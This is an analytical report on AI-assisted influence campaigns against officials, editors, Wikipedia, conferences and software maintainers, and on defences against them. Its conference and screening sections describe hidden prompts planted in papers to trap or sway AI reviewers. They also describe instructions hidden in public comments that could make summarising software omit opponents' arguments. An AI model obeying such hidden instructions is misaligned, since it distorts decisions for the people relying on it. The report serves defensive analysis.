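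Anthropic found an operation against gatekeepers, which it attributes with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A social media company would have seen only part of it. The operator used Claude to profile 18 members of the European Parliament and to compile dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The operator also had Claude write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, and told it not to mention the UAE in either speech. A delegate listening to the speeches would have had little reason to suspect that a government was involved.

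Anthropic says it may see an operation while the operators are still building it but can no longer see it once it goes live. Its account of the UAE case is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. One passage says it was delivered in a live session, while another says Anthropic cannot confirm that it reached its audience. The logs are good evidence of what the operator planned but poor evidence of how any delegate or legislator responded.

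### Open-weight models

A company has logs of a campaign only if the operator uses its service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's files, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer then has no record of the prompts and no account to ban.

OpenAI observed in October 2025 that the operators it caught were increasingly using several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) gives the example of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model with open weights. They may have planned to use DeepSeek's online service, which could keep logs, but OpenAI would not see those logs. The case concerned hacking, but operators could divide the work the same way when writing letters to officials.

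Open-weight models would hide a campaign against gatekeepers more completely than they would a mass campaign. Fake accounts still leave traces on social media, whichever model writes their posts. A dozen private emails may leave no evidence outside the recipients' inboxes except a web domain or a payment that an investigator would need a reason to examine.

Such a campaign also doesn't need the best available model. In 2020, GPT-3's letters to state legislators got almost as many replies as students' letters did, and current open-weight models write far better than GPT-3. Operators can run these models without an AI company seeing what they do, so the operators who appear in AI companies' reports may be the less careful ones.

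### What measures of reach leave out

OpenAI placed the Burke Institute low in level 3 of the Breakout Scale, but wrote that the operation was significant less for its audience than for the infrastructure it had built. The scale does not measure assets that an operator could use later.

The scale also has no level for one official who quietly changes their mind. If a fake consultancy persuaded a regulator's adviser to weaken a single clause in a rule, there might be no posts or news stories to count, so the change would hardly register. If investigators could prove the connection, however, the operation would jump to level 6, which covers policy responses. The same change would be rated differently depending on whether anyone had found the evidence.

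Anthropic rated the UAE operation level 3 because it was active on several social media platforms, where it had about 300 fake accounts. A higher rating would have required evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy. The operation's files on European legislators could have mattered more than the fake accounts, but they apparently did not raise the rating.

An operation can also rate highly and have little effect. In 2016 Russian operators organised two opposing demonstrations in Houston and encouraged one side to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen people attended one protest and about 60 the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still rates this as level 6, because investigators who had found the plan beforehand would have needed to treat it as urgent. He presents the scale as a guide to potential impact and warns that a politician may repeat an operation's message in a debate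 and still lose.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also considers individual conversations with AI and how well an operation has joined a community. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 call for ways to evaluate "relationship building and community integration". In a campaign against gatekeepers, investigators would also need to record which decision the operator wanted to change and what the gatekeeper decided. They would still have to estimate what the gatekeeper would have decided without the campaign.

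### How many campaigns remain hidden?

Known cases are a poor guide to the real number of campaigns when detection rates differ. If investigators find a fixed share of campaigns, then

estimated real campaigns = known campaigns ÷ detection rate

Suppose investigators know of 20 mass campaigns and 5 campaigns against gatekeepers. If they detect 80% of the mass campaigns and 10% of the others, the real totals are 25 and 50. Gatekeepers would then be the more common target, despite accounting for only a fifth of known cases. All the figures in this example are invented, and other detection rates give different answers:

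| Mass campaigns detected | Gatekeeper campaigns detected | Real mass campaigns | Real gatekeeper campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 20% | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 50% | 25 | 10 |
| 20% | 10% | 100 | 50 |

With these case counts, gatekeeper campaigns outnumber mass campaigns only if they are detected at less than a quarter of the rate. In the last row, gatekeeper campaigns are still harder to detect, but the difference is too small to make them more common than mass campaigns.

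Five cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if investigators knew they detected exactly 10% of cases, finding five would be compatible with a real total of about 20 to 110.

Overlap between independent investigations could help estimate detection rates. If one team found ten campaigns, another found eight and four appeared on both lists, the second team would have found 40% of the first team's cases. If that were its general detection rate, its eight cases would imply a total of 20. But investigators share information. Anthropic found an operation in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI, and another in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Tips increase the overlap, so this method would underestimate the total.

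A lack of known cases should make hidden gatekeeper campaigns seem slightly less likely, although it cannot rule them out. This is because finding no cases is at least as likely if there are no campaigns as if there are some. If each campaign had a 10% chance of being detected, ten campaigns would all escape notice about 35% of the time, compared with a 100% chance of finding no cases if there were no campaigns.

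An undetected campaign may also have failed. If all twelve officials delete a deceptive email without thinking about it, nobody reports it and no decision changes. To estimate how many campaigns succeed undetected, researchers would need to know how many campaigns exist and how often the undetected ones work, but neither figure is available.

### The harm of false suspicion

Looking harder for hidden campaigns also means accusing more innocent people. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 letters to an agency are deceptive, and that a check catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 16 deceptive letters and 49 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged letters would be honest. These rates are invented too, but any check will have this problem when deception is rare.

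The errors would probably affect outsiders most. People writing in a second language may use a chatbot to correct their grammar, and newcomers have no colleagues to vouch for them. Someone can also work for a covert operation in good faith, as the Latin American researchers employed by the Social Research Center seem to have done. Treating them as agents would punish people the operators had deceived.

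Officials can also use suspicion to dismiss real opposition. An official who called all the opposition to the South Coast rules artificial would have ignored residents with genuine worries about costs.

Influence operations also make false accusations. Anthropic describes a Chinese operation that planned to report Uyghur journalists abroad to social media platforms in large numbers and, apparently, to discredit them as fronts for foreign interests. If editors and officials rejected people on suspicion alone, an operator could silence a critic without persuading anyone that the critic was wrong.

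## Which defences work without shutting outsiders out?

The defences that exclude the fewest people check submissions, or limit how much one person can decide, without asking outsiders to prove who they are. Identity checks make more sense for people in powerful positions, such as software maintainers or journal editors, than for people who only want to send a comment. Machine learning conferences and a non-profit that trains Wikipedia editors have published figures on their measures, but the evidence for most other defences consists only of individual cases.

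### Checking that a person is real

After the emails about gas heaters, the South Coast air district began to consider requiring human verification for every comment, Planning Magazine reports. This could range from an online puzzle to an identity document, and the options differ in what they prove and whom they discourage from commenting.

| Check | What it establishes | How an operator could pass it | Whom it may exclude |
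|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, or a question about local ties | The sender knows a plausible answer | Look it up in a voter or marketing database | Very few people |
| Confirmation link sent by email | Somebody controls the inbox | Create many inboxes | People who miss or distrust the message |
| Calls to a random sample of senders | Whether those people wrote the letters | Use only the names of people who agreed | Nobody, if an unanswered call doesn't count against a letter |
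| Identity document | The sender has a real person's papers | Recruit real people | Dissidents, and people without papers |

Nader Afzalan, a professor at Berkeley, suggests asking for a postcode or a fact that shows a stake in the issue, such as whether someone commenting on bike lanes cycles regularly. Kelly Hickler also favours postcodes, because people may stay silent if they fear an agency will leak their data. But a postcode would hardly have slowed CiviClick, which had a database of more than half a million people.

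Stricter checks can distort an agency's picture of public opinion even if they stop every fake. Suppose 500 tenants support a rule and 500 homeowners oppose it, and an identity check deters a fifth of the tenants and a twentieth of the homeowners. The agency would then count 54% against the rule instead of a tie.

Calling a sample of senders avoids this problem. If a tenth of the letters are forged and staff get answers from 30 randomly chosen senders, there is a 96% chance that at least one will deny having written the letter. However, only five of the roughly 175 people the air district contacted replied, and at that rate it would need to contact about 1,050 people to hear from 30. A sample also can't show which of the other letters are forged, so the fair response is to distrust the number of letters but still read their arguments.

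Editors have an easier job because they deal with fewer people. Phoning a freelance writer before publishing their first article would take a few minutes, and the operators behind the Iranian journalists would have needed someone who could talk convincingly about the article. A video call is weaker evidence of identity or knowledge than it used to be. The fake Kuleba deceived Senator Cardin for part of one, and some job applicants have had ChatGPT supply their answers during interviews. Records that someone else keeps are harder to fake, so a call to the University of Bergen would probably have exposed Manuel Godsin.

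Payment can also work as an identity check. In 2025 Wired removed an article by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance writer who could not supply the details its payment system needed. A suspicious editor had run the text through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human-written. The payment check doesn't stop an operator who offers articles for free. If a real writer needs to hide from a government or an employer, the editor can check the name privately and print a pseudonym.

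Some communities check contributors before giving them more power. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, requires prospective developers to have existing developers vouch for their cryptographic keys, usually after meeting them and seeing an identity document. This is hard for volunteers who live far from any other developer. The conference website OpenReview lets people with a university or company email address register at once, while others may wait up to two weeks for approval. Neither check would stop a government that assigned a real employee to join.

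### Limiting floods

An institution can respond to a flood of submissions by making it harder to submit in bulk or easier to reject poor material. ICML does the first by requiring a qualified reviewer to be nominated for every paper, and by requiring anyone who submits four or more papers to help run the review process. A paper mill would then need qualified people as well as papers. New researchers may not know anyone who qualifies, though ICML allows exceptions.

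Compulsory reviewing may also encourage shortcuts. Agarwal and colleagues report that ICML caught 506 reviewers using AI in 2026 after they had agreed not to, and that 398 of them (79%) were reviewing as a condition of submitting a paper. That figure would suggest a problem only if such reviewers made up a smaller share of all reviewers under the same rule.

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion, which can take a week. One editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that the site had to be able to delete bogus text as quickly as people could generate it. The rule applies only to clear cases, such as an article that still contains a chatbot's remarks to its user. Careful operators will remove such remarks, but deleting the obvious cases quickly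 gives volunteers more time to review other articles.

Wikipedia added a gentler measure in September 2026. Its editing software now shows a warning when someone pastes text that still carries hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning delays an honest newcomer by a few seconds, but it doesn't stop anyone who is determined to continue.

Sharing warnings saves a community from investigating the same material repeatedly. The fact-checkers that Operation Overload targeted did this successfully, but Jordi Ilić told SEE Check that other newsrooms might not recognise the manipulation. People outside the network therefore remain exposed unless members publish what they know.

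French Wikipedia volunteers have tried sharing lists of websites. The French news outlet Next identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. Editors can use the list to choose which references to check, but a site that uses AI can still be accurate. Small publishers would also need a way to get a mistaken entry removed.

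Public agencies can make flooding less rewarding by weighing arguments instead of counting messages, as American federal law already allows. This helps little if the messages make different arguments, as in the overload Wagner described, and it favours people who can write like lawyers. Staff can partly correct for this bias by treating a resident's account of daily life as evidence, even if it cites no statute.

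Officials can survey a random sample to find out how many people hold a view. With 1,000 answers, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points, regardless of how many letters a consultant sends. An operator can't volunteer for the sample because the officials choose whom to ask. But surveys cost money, and they give people who hardly care the same weight as people whose homes are at stake.

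### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

English Wikipedia made its rules on AI much stricter within four months. A guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), advised against using language models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, editors banned using AI to generate or rewrite any article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. They may still use it to correct their own prose and, with care, to translate. Lebleu, the editor who proposed the ban, told Adair that an AI agent can cause disruption 24 hours a day (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026).

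The German edition had voted for a similar ban in February, by 208 votes to 108. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the ban also covers discussion pages, which even some supporters considered excessive. Some opponents wanted to require a two-thirds majority, which the proposal would have missed by three votes. Others called the ban unenforceable because editors have no reliable way to prove that someone used AI. Under the policy, administrators should not block anyone in cases of doubt.

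That restraint protects people whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. Under the English rule, according to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors should likewise check whether text meets the site's main content policies rather than reject it for its style alone. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, says that even a very high score from an AI detector does not justify immediate deletion. Volunteers look at the author's other edits and open the sources. In an article about a beetle, they found that a French source was real but was about a different species.

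### Checking sources instead of authors

The best figures on this approach come from Wiki Education, a non-profit that recruits roughly 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, mostly through university courses. It ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram's detector, which flagged 178, none from before ChatGPT's launch. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two-thirds contained claims that did not appear in the real sources they cited. About half the staff spent a month checking the flagged articles, probably much longer than the students had spent producing them.

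Wiki Education then changed its training and began checking participants' edits almost as they made them. Participants got an automatic email when the detector flagged their text, and staff removed flagged text from live articles. Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles in autumn 2025, based on the earlier trend, but 5% of the 6,357 new editors did.

This is encouraging, but there was no control group, and the 25% is a projection. Some participants may also have learned to disguise AI text instead of avoiding it. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation has no good way to measure how much AI text the detector misses.

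The follow-up to a flag affects outsiders more than the flag itself. Staff ask the participant to quote the passage that supports each claim, and a participant who can do this may restore the text. A student with an unusual style can pass this test because it checks whether the text is verifiable.

An influence operation could also pass a source check. A careful operator can cite only the accurate sources that are favourable, and deleting a true criticism, as Portland's contractor allegedly did, leaves no source to check. Checking sources protects Wikipedia against false claims, but editors still need to compare versions of an article to see what has been removed.

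### How conferences punish undisclosed AI use

In 2026, ICML used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who had broken their promise not to use AI. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their nominated reviewers had broken this promise. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs, which left some papers with fewer reviewers. The offenders' co-authors also lost the papers they had submitted together.

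ICML offered reviewers two policies, one that banned AI and one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to work under the ban, which makes the penalties easier to defend than a ban imposed on everyone. ICML's *LLM Policy* also describes a randomised comparison of the two policies, which should eventually provide better evidence than exists for most defences.

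In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), a researcher named Atito calls the traps a "poor mechanism" and says reviewers take too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure". Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it. Both may be right, since the trap caught people who had broken an explicit promise but did not reduce the workload that tempted them to break it.

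Hidden instructions that favour an author are a separate offence. In a 2025 statement reproduced by Willison, ICML's organisers called them misconduct and compared them to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even if the reviewer was never supposed to accept it.

Other conferences rely more on disclosure. ICLR rejects papers whose authors used AI extensively without saying so, and holds reviewers responsible for invented references and false claims in their reviews. NeurIPS requires that people write most of the text of papers in its 2026 position paper track, and that authors state how they used AI. Such rules are little work for honest authors, but they are hard to enforce against someone who lies skilfully.

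A penalty at one conference can follow a researcher to others. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says the conference collects violators' names and may give them to other organisations that ask. For collusion, NeurIPS may also inform the offenders' universities. Sharing this information makes it harder for a colluding group to start again elsewhere, but it also makes a mistaken finding much more damaging. A junior researcher with no powerful colleagues would find it hardest to recover, so it is important that researchers can appeal before the conference shares their names.

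### Limits on insiders

Publishers have started checking their own editors' connections. In July 2025 the publisher Frontiers said it was retracting 122 articles after finding a network of authors and editors who had reviewed papers despite undisclosed conflicts of interest. It linked the network to more than 4,000 articles at other publishers. The case shows that records of who reviewed whom can expose collusion, but Frontiers found the network only after publishing the articles.

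Requiring people to disclose their interests in advance takes little effort and excludes few of them. It won't stop a determined liar, but it makes hiding a sponsor a clear breach of the rules, as Wikipedia's requirement for paid editors does. The European committee on AI standards could require consultants to name their clients. If a group of exiles needs to keep its donors secret, a committee secretary could hold the information privately.

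Random assignment makes it harder to reach a friendly editor. If PLOS ONE assigned every paper at random in proportion to editors' workloads, each paper mill submission would have about a 1.3% chance of reaching one of the 45 suspicious editors. But the journal lets authors recommend an editor, which defeats this protection. Random assignment also helps less in small fields, where a journal may have only two or three editors who understand the paper.

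Having a second maintainer also helps, provided that someone else must approve each change and release. Adding one isn't enough, since Jia Tan was the second maintainer of XZ Utils. If an attacker had a 5% chance of controlling each of two maintainers independently, the chance of controlling both would be 0.25%, but it would be much higher if the first had chosen the second. An unpaid volunteer usually can't recruit a careful colleague, so companies that depend on the software may need to pay for one. A project can also build its packages automatically from the public code, which would have made the script that activated the XZ Utils back door much harder to hide.

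Rotation limits how long an infiltrator can use a captured position. Fixed terms would have made Croatian Wikipedia's administrators stand for re-election, but sockpuppets could have voted in those elections too. Without voter eligibility rules like the Serbian edition's, rotation gives a patient infiltrator more vacancies to fill. It also removes some of a committee's most experienced members.

Outside appeal is unusual among these defences because it helps outsiders directly, by letting a blocked newcomer ask people beyond the local faction to review the decision. In 2024, Wikimedia's communities elected a committee that can take cases where an edition's own procedures have failed. Croatian editors had no such body for years. The committee's members may not speak the language of the edition they are reviewing, and an operator would have reason to seek seats on it. Nobody has measured how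 much such a body reduces capture.

### When screening tools make mistakes or become targets

AI detectors are most useful for deciding what a person should examine first. ICLR uses them this way and punishes an author only if a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence, such as an invented reference. Even a good detector can be less reliable on text that isn't ordinary prose. Pangram wrongly flagged bibliographies and outlines by some Wiki Education participants, so staff turned off the alerts for those exercises. Other flags were correct but misleading, because students had copied AI-written passages already on Wikipedia.

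Older detectors were especially likely to mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. In 2023 Stanford researchers tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors classified 61% as AI-written. Newer tools appear to be much more accurate, but an agency should test any tool on writing by the kinds of people who send it comments. If 20,000 comments were human-written, a tool with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag 200 of them, while one with a rate of one in 10,000 would flag two.

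For public comments, accuracy isn't even the main problem, because detecting AI doesn't reveal whether the named person agreed to the message.

Operators can also attack the tools. Someone with access to a detector can rewrite a letter until it passes. Software that sorts or summarises comments may follow instructions hidden in them, as the chatbots that wrote peer reviews did. Such instructions could make it leave out an opponent's best argument. An operator might also send clumsy AI-written letters supporting the other side, hoping officials will dismiss that side's real letters too. Staff can reduce these risks by removing hidden text and reading a random sample of all submissions, including those the software ranked lowest.

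### Threat reports from AI companies

Brandt argues that AI companies should routinely publish reports on influence operations, as social media companies came to do over the past decade. AI companies can see activity that platforms and governments may miss. Regular reports would create a public record, give researchers and journalists leads, and help other companies act. For example, in the Burke Institute case, Meta removed related accounts after reviewing information from OpenAI.

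Reports help gatekeepers only if they arrive in time and contain usable details. An editor needs the fake writers' names and email addresses more than an estimate of their audience. A company could send those details privately to affected newsrooms before publishing its report.

The main weakness is that the companies choose which cases to investigate and what to disclose. A company has little commercial reason to expose a large customer or its own political allies. OpenAI's president, for example, helped fund Leading the Future, whose vendor appears to have used the Acutus platform. There is no evidence that OpenAI suppressed a report about Acutus, but outsiders can't check what any company leaves out. A common reporting format and access for independent researchers would make selective reporting easier to notice. Neither measure would reveal operators who run open-weight models on their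 own computers.

This defence also depends on companies examining what people ask their chatbots. A dissident who uses a false name to write to foreign officials can look much like a covert operator. Reporting more routinely could therefore expose or silence the people it is meant to protect, unless companies remove identifying details and let banned users appeal.

### Anonymity and openness

Anonymity and open access protect false fronts for the same reasons they protect dissidents, newcomers and people without money or connections. Barkeep49, an influential Wikipedia editor who supported the AI ban, is one of many who prefer not to give their real names. A list of names could endanger editors in China, where a Wikimedia official feared extortion and persecution. Collecting identities to prevent infiltration could also help an operator who wants to threaten trusted members.

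AI has made the dilemma worse by weakening an older, more open test. Wikipedia's editors used to judge newcomers partly by whether they wrote coherently and knew the subject, as Sage Ross explains in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Anyone could pass by doing good work, without showing identification or knowing the right people. Now that chatbots can imitate that work, communities may fall back on credentials and personal connections, which outsiders are less likely to have.

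A community can reduce some of the conflict by checking who people are without publishing their names. Afzalan suggests letting people comment anonymously once an agency has validated them. An independent organisation could do the checking and tell the agency only that the sender is a real resident who has not already commented. That would stop one operator from posing as 1,000 residents, but the operator could still pay 1,000 real residents to lend their names. The organisation's records could also be a target for theft.

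Communities can also match their checks to the power a person wants. Someone who corrects a sentence on Wikipedia or reports a software bug needs no identity check, because others can examine the contribution. Someone who wants to block other editors or release code to millions of computers can reasonably face a longer wait, a second approver and perhaps a private identity check. This lets most outsiders contribute, but it excludes some capable people from the most powerful roles, and a patient operator with real employees can still meet every requirement.
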